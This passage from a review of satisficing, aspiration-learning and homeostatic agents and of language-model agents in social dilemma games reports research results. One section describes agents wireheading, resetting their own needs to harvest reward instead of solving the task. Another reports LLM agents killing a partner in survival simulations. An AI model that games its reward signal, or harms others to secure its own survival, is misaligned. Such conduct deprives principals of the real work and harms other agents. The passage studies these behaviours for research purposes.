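| 0 or lower | Both agents if both contribute or both keep, or a lone keeper |

An agent that keeps its unit while its partner contributes is satisfied only briefly. The partner gets −0.25, chooses at random again and soon keeps its own unit too, which leaves both with 0. Both aspirations drop to 1 after about 60 rounds, and the agents then need about 8 more rounds on average to contribute at the same time. After that, both are satisfied and never change their choices again.

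They cannot settle on mutual keeping instead, because both aspirations would have to be 0 or lower. The two payoffs never add up to less than 0, so aspirations that start above 0 always have a positive sum. A lone contributor also cannot become satisfied with −0.25. Its aspiration is a weighted average of its starting level and its past rewards, so it stays above the lowest of them.

The speed of the drift matters more when there are more options. When each agent can contribute up to 10 units and both contribute the same amount, each gets 0.1 per unit it contributes. Both contributing 7 units therefore satisfies the agents once their aspirations have fallen to 0.7. Agents choosing at random both contribute all 10 units in only 1 round out of 121 on average, so aspirations that fall quickly are likely to reach a level where a worse outcome satisfies them. Aspirations that fall slowly give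 the agents more time to find the best outcome.

High aspirations help agents cooperate only if those aspirations can fall. In the simulation reported in *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, agents have a fixed aspiration level and try to copy a neighbour's strategy when their reward falls below it. Moderate aspirations led to almost complete cooperation. Very high aspirations led to no more cooperation than in the ordinary game, where agents reconsider their strategies whether or not they are satisfied.

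### Cooperation without concern for others

Aspiration learners are plain satisficers, because no other agent's payoff enters their learning rule. Stimpson and Goodrich nevertheless describe lowering one's aspirations as a way of showing respect for how one's choices affect others. An agent that keeps its unit and gets 1.25 is satisfied while its partner gets −0.25, and the exploitation ends only because the partner changes its action. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) classifies such rules as "purely intrinsic", because a player becomes less likely to switch as its own payoff rises.

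This indifference can cost both agents. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, give an example in which agent 1 gets 3 from action A whatever agent 2 does:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

If agent 1's aspiration is 3 or less when it plays A, it keeps playing A. Both agents would be better off with B and left, but agent 1 no longer tries other actions. An agent that used its surplus to help others would have a reason to keep trying them, because B can give agent 2 more while still giving agent 1 enough.

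### Comparison with learners that maximise

Stimpson and Goodrich judged learning rules by two standards. Agents that use the same rule should reach a Pareto-efficient outcome together, and selfish agents should not be able to exploit them.

Q-learning agents, which estimate the long-run reward of each action and usually choose the one with the highest estimate, met only the second standard. Groups of 2, 3 and 10 agents played 10,000 rounds per trial, with 200 trials for each group size. Cooperation was infrequent at every size, and most groups settled on keeping everything. Letting the agents remember what everyone did in the previous round made no significant difference.

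Agents that learn to predict one another did no better. In this game, contributing a unit lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so its predictions don't affect how it compares its options. In groups of five agents with three units each, the average payoff was 0.5 when agents ignored expected rewards and fell to 0.012 as they became more sensitive to them.

Across 500 games, pairs of aspiration learners usually ended at or near full contribution. Giving each agent more units lowered the average payoff somewhat, mainly because agents settled on outcomes slightly worse than full contribution.

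Larger groups did worse. With ten agents and a moderate number of units each, the average payoff had fallen towards 0.5, which is what agents would earn by choosing at random. If each agent has one unit and chooses at random, the chance that everyone contributes in a given round is 1 in 4 for two agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Before that happens, aspirations can fall far enough for agents to accept less equal outcomes. With *k* = 0.6, eight contributors get 0.5 each while two agents that keep their units get 2 each. If everyone's aspiration has fallen to 0.5, this outcome is permanent because it is a satisfaction equilibrium, in which every agent meets its own threshold.

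### How a partner can exploit an aspiration

A defector, which always keeps its unit, gains little from an aspiration learner. In the game with two agents and one unit each, the learner gets 0 against a defector if it keeps its unit and −0.25 if it contributes. Its aspiration starts at 1.5 and, with *h* = 0.99, takes about 255 rounds to fall to 0. Until then the learner contributes half the time, which gives the defector an average of 0.625 per round. Afterwards the learner soon settles on keeping its unit, and the defector gets 0 per round from then on, compared with 1 from mutual contribution.

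With more units to contribute, the learner might settle permanently on contributing a small amount. Stimpson and Goodrich prove that it avoids this with a probability as close to 1 as desired if its aspiration starts at 0 or higher and falls slowly enough. For 10 units, their formula gives a probability of at least 59 per cent at *h* = 0.99 and more than 99.99 per cent at *h* = 0.999. Raising *h* from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the whole process take about ten times as long. A learner that settles on contributing 1 unit loses only 0.025 per round when *k* is 0.6.

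A cleverer opponent can do more damage by raising the agent's aspirations first, which Crandall and Goodrich call pumping. In one of their games, the agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent: left | Opponent: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | −9 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

The agent can always get at least 2 by playing B. Once it has settled on B, the opponent plays left for a while, so the agent gets 3 per round and its aspiration rises above 2. The opponent then switches to right, which lowers the payoff from B to 2. This is below the agent's aspiration, so the agent chooses at random again and gets −9 whenever it tries A. Eventually its aspiration falls below 2, it returns to B, and the opponent can repeat the cycle.

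The opponent in this test could see the agent's aspiration and its next action. A slower drift reduced the loss, because the aspiration then stayed closer to the agent's actual long-run earnings. In a similar game, a standard learning algorithm with no more information than the agent had still learned to exploit the agent at *h* = 0.99, but not at 0.999.

Crandall and Goodrich respond with a modified rule called SALT, in which aspirations occasionally jump towards levels that have brought high rewards. They report that in any repeated game of this kind, against any opponent, an agent using SALT has a high probability of receiving nearly as much in the long run as its safest action guarantees. Two SALT agents also reach nearly Pareto-efficient outcomes in the vast majority of games.

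These results assume that the same actions always produce the same payoffs. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) notes that earlier research on aspiration learning did not examine noisy payoffs, although many engineering applications have them. Noise could disrupt the basic rule. If mutual contribution yielded 0.9 or 1.1 at random instead of exactly 1, the agents' aspirations would settle near 1 and their payoffs would fall below that level about half the time, so they would keep abandoning an outcome that was good on average.

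### Agents with bodily needs

Animals keep their energy, temperature and other internal states within a safe range, so they don't try to eat as much as possible. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the designer gives an agent a set point for each internal state and a "drive" that grows as the states move away from their set points. The reward for each step is proportional to how much the drive falls.

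Suppose the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and a piece of food adds 0.1. For an agent at −0.4, eating lowers the drive from 0.16 to 0.09. At −0.1, eating lowers it only from 0.01 to 0, and at 0, eating raises the drive. The agent therefore loses interest in food as it becomes full, but this alone gives it no reason to pass food to anyone else.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked what else such an agent needs in order to share. Their first experiment resembles tests with capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot get any itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode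 ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

They trained the agent with the food under four conditions. It could

- regulate only its own energy
- regulate only its own energy but see its partner's
- have its partner's drive added to its own with a weight of 0.5, without seeing its partner's energy
- have both the added drive and the view of its partner's energy.

Over 20 training runs per condition, agents in the first two conditions rarely passed food, and their partners soon starved. In the other two, both agents stayed alive for long periods. Agents that could not see their partner's energy level passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food mostly when their partner's energy was low.

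The result was the same when the agent had to carry food from one end of a corridor to a partner trapped at the other, and in an open field where both agents could move. In the field, an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move again until its partner fed it, and sudden accidents sometimes caused this. Because either agent might later need the other's help, even a self-interested agent could have had a reason to keep its partner alive, but agents without the added drive did not learn to do so.

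In the first two environments, seeing the partner's need was unsurprisingly not enough on its own, because the partner could do nothing in return and its energy did not affect the reward of the agent with the food. Adding the partner's drive to the agent's own changes what the agent is trying to achieve, and amounts to rewarding it for what the partner receives. If payoffs are measured as relief from need, a weight of 0.5 on the partner's drive corresponds to a self-weight of two thirds.

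A coupled agent may help before its own need is met, so it is not quite a satisficing agent. With the squared drives from the example above, and ignoring the time it takes to carry food, an agent at −0.2 lowers the combined drive by 0.03 if it eats. Passing the food to a partner at −0.5 lowers the combined drive by 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, so the agent passes it on. If the partner is at −0.3, passing the food lowers the combined drive by only 0.025, so the agent eats. The agent passes food on once its partner's shortfall is about twice its own, whereas a satisficing agent with a threshold of 0 would always eat first.

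### Reading a partner's need

Real agents cannot usually look inside one another. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depends on its energy in a fixed way. The agent with the food learns to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applies the same decoder to its partner's. In the corridor, the two agents survived for the following numbers of steps on average:

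| Agent with the food | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Sees partner's decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to decoded energy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and sees expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled and sees decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Coupling made the largest difference. Training the decoder helped too, although coupled agents' results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man had not expected coupled agents with an untrained decoder to share at all, and could not fully explain why these agents did.

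The method works because both agents express a given energy level in the same way. An agent that applied its own decoder to a differently built partner could misread the partner's energy level.

### When coupling is too weak or food too scarce

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with an agent that does not learn. The agent predicts how each sequence of actions would affect its own internal state and picks the one with the best result. The partner's distress can affect this choice only by being multiplied by a coupling strength and added to the agent's own distress. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the partner's death does not end the agent's episode, which removes one possible selfish reason to help.

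In the simplest test, the agent has an energy of 0.55, its partner has 0.20, and there is one piece of food. The agent eats the food if the coupling strength is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner if the strength is above that. Without coupling, the two end with energies of 0.79 and 0.19. With a coupling strength of 0.95, they end with 0.54 and 0.44. The sum is 0.98 in both cases, so sharing does not raise welfare measured as total energy, but it more than doubles the energy of the worse-off agent.

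In a corridor task, helping also raised the two agents' combined total. The coupled agent fetched food, carried it past a hazard and gave it to its partner at the ninth step. By helping, it ended with 0.605 instead of 0.745, while its partner ended with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal disconnected the coupling or fed it a wrong value for the partner's energy, the agent stopped helping, although its planner and possible actions were unchanged.

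The switching point of 0.91 applies only to that first situation. In the corridor, a coupling strength of 0.25 was enough for the agent to help when energy use was low. With medium or high energy use, which also changed how much energy food provided, the agent did not help at any strength tested, up to 1. More concern for the partner does not lead to helping if the agent cannot deliver food in time or lacks the energy for the journey. Even when helping was feasible, the strongest coupling left the helper much worse off than weaker coupling did.

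Sanyal repeated each main condition 64 times with identical results, but the tasks involve no chance, so the repetitions add no evidence beyond a single run. As Sanyal acknowledges, a partner's energy could not affect the choices of an agent without coupling. The experiments show how coupling works in this design, but they don't rule out more complex agents helping for other reasons.

### Learning one objective before another

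A designer who wants an agent to secure its own needs first can rank the agent's objectives instead of adding them up. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for training such an agent, which learns to maximise a first reward and uses a second only to choose among the policies that do so.

In one version, the agent keeps a separate estimate of each action's long-run value for each objective. Suppose it has three options:

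| Action | Value for first objective | Value for second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 1 |
| B | 4.99 | 8 |
| C | 3.00 | 20 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent treats A and B as tied on the first objective and rules out C. It then picks B, which has the higher value on the second objective. When it updates its estimates for the second objective, it considers only future actions that would also pass the first comparison, because it will choose only from those.

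Skalse and colleagues prove that this process reaches the correct ranking of objectives if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent tries every action in every state often enough, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest real difference between action values. A designer usually cannot know this difference in advance. With a larger tolerance, the agent may give up some of the first objective, but the total loss is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. For example, a tolerance of 0.05 and a γ of 0.99 allow a loss of up to 5.

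Another version trains a neural network on all objectives at once but at different speeds. It improves the first objective fastest, then improves the second while penalising any drop in the first.

These methods maximise the first reward instead of stopping at a threshold, so they do not produce a satisficing agent by themselves. In the giving game, an agent that ranks its own payoff first and its partner's second never gives anything, because every gift lowers its own payoff. To get a satisficing agent, the designer has to cap the first reward at the threshold, as in the selection rule for satisficing agents.

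A cap on the total reward is harder to use in a task with many steps. One solution is to reward each increase in the capped total, provided the agent can observe how much it has earned so far. With a cap of 4, an agent that earns 3 and then 5 would receive 3 and then 1, because its capped total rises from 3 to 4 in the second step.

The experiments by Skalse and colleagues put safety first and performance second, so they do not test whether an agent that has secured its own needs will help others. Their lexicographic methods generally compared well with other methods that limit risk, but no version was best in every experiment. In a large grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest but never earned any reward. Two other lexicographic agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of their competitors.

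In a simulated road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as random driving. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues call failing gracefully. A satisficing agent that failed this way would help others without having learned to look after itself. This can't happen under the exact rule, because an agent below its threshold ignores its second objective. But if the agent never learns which actions serve the first objective better, they may all look tied, and it then chooses between them by the second objective.

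### Satisfying the signal without doing the task

Agents that seek only a limited amount of reward might seem safer than agents that always seek more, since they can gain only so much by cheating. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a single agent in a small grid world, where it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of up to 1.

It also had three needs: seeing new parts of the grid, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it began at 0.75. The agent was rewarded when the drive fell. Over an episode, these rewards added up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent could earn at most 0.75 from them.

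Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to 0. These agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. In a second task, the results were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Researchers call this kind of tampering with one's own reward signal wireheading.

The agents did not follow the plan that would have earned them the most reward. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, while one that reset its needs once or twice and then solved the task could earn at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The agents that could reset their needs still behaved almost at random. Their needs stayed close to 0 throughout, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from satiation.

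Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which would keep its needs low without any skill. It would already get most of the reward from satiation, and frequent small rewards for well-timed resets might drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A price on the reset solved the problem. In one version of the first task, the results were:

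| Agent's reward | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped the agent learn as long as it could relieve them only by acting on the world. Metoyer reports that the results did not support nine hypotheses, including the prediction that a cost of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task.

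When their needs grew quickly, many agents without a reset failed in a different way. They kept picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this, compared with none at 1/160. Agents did not do this persistently in the second task, so the failure depends on the environment.

The experiments tested one learning algorithm on two small tasks, with no other agents present. They also added the task reward to the reward for satiation, so they do not show what would happen if the agent put its own needs before helping. But they suggest that a satisficing agent's threshold should apply to something the agent cannot easily set for itself. Otherwise the agent may count its needs as met while its principal's resources run out.

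Coupled agents could have a similar weakness. If an agent's distress depends on its estimate of a partner's need, distorting the estimate relieves the distress just as effectively as feeding the partner. The food-sharing agents had no action that would distort the estimate. Yoshida and Man also trained the decoder only to recover the agent's own energy accurately, so the agent gained nothing by learning to see a hungry partner as full.

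## Language models in social dilemma games

A language model can play a game without any training on it. The experimenter describes the rules and payoffs in a prompt, the model replies with a move, and a program calculates the result. The points are worth nothing outside the game, so experimenters cannot assume that the model will try to earn them. Some studies leave the objective open and observe what the model does by default. Others tell it to maximise its own points or the group's, and measure how well it pursues the assigned objective.

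### Models without a stated objective

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model share a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose their catches, saw what the others had taken and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The prompts avoided steering the models towards cooperation or greed. Most of the fifteen models never sustained the lake, or either of two similar resources, for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the rate fell to 33 per cent.

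Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resources last significantly longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

In early studies, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than traditional models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o1 and found that groups with more reasoning models earned less in repeated play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for a public goods game in which agents could enforce norms. Traditional models cooperated about as much as people do, while reasoning models often relied on others to contribute.

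However, cooperation by the older models is weak evidence of altruism. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both the agent and the group. Self-interested and altruistic agents would both cooperate every time, but these models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time on average.

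### Contributions that benefit nobody

A newer experiment includes a case in which contributing helps no one. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each agent put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed all savings with probability *p*.

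If every agent contributes an equal share of the target, each gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each agent expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore gains from reaching the target only if *p* is above ½. When people played under these rules in an earlier study, half of the groups met the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent. Four of the five models, each playing with copies of itself, contributed about 20 units at every positive risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share.

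At zero risk, the units in the pool are simply lost, so neither a self-interested nor an altruistic agent would contribute. Average contributions per agent were:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and own-payoff goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
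| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. Removing such phrases changed little. Contributions fell sharply for three models when the prompt also said that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent. Huynh and colleagues did not test a group-payoff goal, so the drop may come from giving the models any clear goal, not specifically a selfish one.

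In separate questions, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified which strategy paid more and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. Huynh and colleagues call this pattern a default, a term that describes behaviour without implying a motive. Strong risk aversion could explain equal contributions at every positive risk, but not contributions at zero risk.

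A model's default behavior can work in a group of its own copies but fail in a mixed group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in every round except the last, when it contributed nothing.

### Self-interested models and four ways to sustain cooperation

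Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did state an objective. They told every model to maximise its own total points, which makes it a self-interested agent by instruction, and had it play four dilemmas:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as for the two project partners
- the Traveler's Dilemma, with requests from $2 to $5
- a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
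- a public goods game with three agents, in which each contributed unit pays half a unit to everyone.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played one another in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

When the agents played only once, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit about 80 per cent of the time. Gemini without reasoning and Qwen defected like the reasoning models, so reasoning no longer separated cooperators from defectors. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all models on text produced by reasoning models. Because the instruction called for defection, the newer models' choices show that they played competently and are not evidence of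 a selfish disposition.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game. With repetition, the same agents played again with probability 0.8 after each round, which is above the ½ needed for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma. With reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw how their new partner had recently played. In a fuller version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had played.

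A mediator is a published rule that plays for any agent that delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by choosing its own move. A contract attaches payments to actions. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2, the defector ends with 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator with 0 + 2 = 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

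*CoopEval* proves a theorem about all four mechanisms. If every agent strictly prefers some outcome of the original game to one of its Nash equilibria, then with mediators or contracts, agents can achieve that outcome's payoffs in an equilibrium of the extended game. The same holds for repetition and for the fuller version of reputation, if further rounds are likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no agent would gain by failing to carry out a threat when the time came.

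The proof uses a trigger strategy, in which all agents follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. In these dilemmas, it is still an equilibrium for all agents to always defect and reject every contract.

Although the theorem covers all four mechanisms, they worked very differently in practice. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

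| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models used reputation poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Making further rounds less likely increased cooperation, although it should weaken the incentive to cooperate. Contracts worked better, partly because one good proposal was enough for everyone and the choice of action afterwards was simple. But the gains under contracts were uneven. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on the same scale, and Claude earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

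The last column comes from a simulation in which users move to models that earn more. Each model's share of the population grew or shrank with its payoff over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and average payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that used the mechanism well, and nearly all outcomes became cooperative. The models mostly cited their own payoffs as reasons for their choices. As in the proofs about binding deals, self-interested agents came close to the result that altruists would want, provided that the mediator's rule or the contract was enforced.

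### Agents told to maximise total welfare

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) prompted four agents sharing a computing system to maximise either their own principal's payoff or total welfare. The agents had 100 units of capacity between them. Each saw the needs and values of all four tasks and submitted one request. If the requests together exceeded capacity, every agent received the same fraction of what it had asked for.

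GPT-4.1 Mini, one of four models in the study, did worse with the altruistic objective. Without a cap on requests, efficiency averaged 0.997 when its agents pursued their own payoffs and 0.825 when they pursued total welfare. The self-interested agents asked for no more than they needed, but the welfare-maximising agents asked for much more.

Some of these agents reasoned that an agent serving the whole system should ask for enough to meet the whole system's demand. Suppose 100 units are available and the four tasks need 10, 20, 30 and 40. If all the agents request what their own tasks need, every task gets enough. If the first agent asks for 100 on behalf of the group, requests add up to 190 and each agent gets about 53 per cent of what it asked for. The first agent then receives 53 units for a task that needs 10, and the other three tasks get about half of what they need. The first agent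 had the right objective but misunderstood its part in the allocation, which was to ask for the 10 units its own task needed.

Abdullah X also compared several institutions, meaning the rules that surround the agents. For GPT-4.1 Mini with the total-welfare objective, the results were:

| Institution | Efficiency | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Cap of 30, hidden from the agents | 0.958 | 0.022 |
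| Cap of 30, visible | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap and a norm to request only what the task needs | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

All the institutions helped. A cap limits the damage from a misguided request even if the agent's reasoning does not change. Telling the agents that the cap was 30 made it less effective, because 30 became a target. Across all four models, agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 decisions when the cap was hidden and in 16 of 256 when it was visible. Among agents with self-interested objectives, the count rose from 0 to 7. When the prompt also described 30 as a maximum and told agents to ask only for what they needed, both counts were 0. Congestion pricing, which charges for demand on a crowded resource, gave the highest efficiency but did not eliminate overclaiming.

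A planned comparison measured the effect of showing the cap. Abdullah X noticed the overclaiming without a cap only after the main analysis, and saw it in one small model across 24 simulated situations, so it is a hypothesis for further testing.

### Large groups and imitation

An objective can also lead to different behaviour depending on how the model interprets it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They requested a collective attitude in half of the prompts, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and a selfish one in the other half. The code could play without further calls to the model, so they could test groups of up to 256 agents.

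Researchers checked every strategy against all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game in which each contributed unit produced two. Collective strategies contributed in 39 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and selfish ones in 8 to 14 per cent. An altruistic agent would contribute every time, unless holding back could persuade others to give more later. Many collective strategies instead contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round.

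In a second game, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the group contributed, so further contributions were wasted. Groups with mostly collective strategies contributed too much. The agents could not communicate, so they could not tell whether the group needed their contributions. Welfare was highest when only about half of the agents had collective prompts.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy others who earned more. The third game in the results is a shared resource that regrows:

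| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of collective agents, and their high earnings encourage others to copy them. In groups of 64 this almost never happens, and selfish agents earn more than collective ones from the same contributions. The agents had no contracts, mediators or records of individual behaviour, so selection for high payoffs lowered welfare for the same reason as in *CoopEval* without a mechanism.

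A larger population has a different effect from a larger group. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection among their five models, always with six agents per game. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute least, because agents could compare themselves only with others in the same game, where the smallest contributor earns the most. At a risk of 90 per cent, these groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. When 30 agents mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed its exact share.

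### One cooperative agent among four others

If agents can talk, a designer may not need to change all of them. Hsing and colleagues used the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and then votes. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect, while a team that defects alone gains 6 at the other's expense. In three of the rounds, the points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively.

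Hsing and colleagues used a larger model, Kimi-K2, to generate arguments for cooperation, then fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-14B on them. They placed this "seed" agent in a team with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent, and a team of five seed agents reached 95.6 per cent.

The seed agent worked mainly through persuasion. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation reached only 38 per cent. Fine-tuning on general reasoning examples had little effect, so extra training alone does not explain the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a prompt to cooperate influenced the team more than the seed agent did, so a seed agent is not always the best option. An agent trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, reducing cooperation among LLaMA models from 62 to 13 per cent.

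More cooperation did not necessarily benefit the team. According to Hsing and colleagues, the opposing team in their main experiments always defected. A team that cooperates against such an opponent loses 6 points in an ordinary round instead of 3, while the opponent gains 6 instead of losing 3. Cooperating therefore raises the combined score from −6 to 0, which an altruistic agent would prefer, but it leaves the team's own principal 3 points worse off. Arguments for retaliation were deliberately left out of the training data, which favoured agents that kept cooperating after being exploited.

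### Prompts that put survival first

In a second environment, Hsing and colleagues used an "altruist" prompt that comes close to a satisficing rule. A hundred agents move around a grid, collect sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Under this prompt, an agent in critical condition must save itself first ("dead helpers can't help"). Otherwise, it should move towards others in critical condition, then use any surplus to help agents that are struggling. The boundary of critical condition serves as the satisficing threshold. The prompt defines success as group welfare, especially that of the worst-off, so the objective of an agent above the threshold is closer to the minimum payoff than to the sum.

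The altruist prompt's rule that agents save themselves first is not strict, because the same prompt also instructs them to accept bad deals to save someone in critical condition. The "exploiter" prompt also instructs agents to deal with immediate danger first, and then to accumulate as much as possible. The two prompts differ mainly in what an agent should do after securing its own survival.

When fine-tuned agents with the altruist prompt made up 20 to 50 per cent of the population, at least 97 per cent of trades among them succeeded. The figure was 76 to 83 per cent for trades between altruists and agents with a neutral prompt, and 30 to 38 per cent for trades among neutral agents. These results do not isolate the effect of telling agents to save themselves first, because the altruists differed from the neutral agents in both training and prompt, and every version of the altruist prompt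 included that instruction.

Other experiments make survival difficult without telling agents how much to prioritise it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. Each could share energy or attack the other, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt did not mention survival as a goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

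An attack by a starving agent is consistent with both self-interest and satisficing, since a satisficing agent below its threshold ignores everyone else. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to observe the agent once it has enough. In a larger simulation with plenty of energy, GPT-4o often shared but still attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1 mini rarely shared and became sedentary after it had enough energy and could no longer reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami call this "satisficing", and it resembles Simon's plain satisficer.

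*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) assigned moral roles to agents in another survival simulation. When resources were scarce and everyone could see one another's roles, agents that returned favours did best in three of four runs. When roles were hidden, agents that helped everyone did best in all four runs, because they spent no time judging others and nobody mistook them for selfish. Selfish agents sometimes killed one another pre-emptively because they saw one another as threats.

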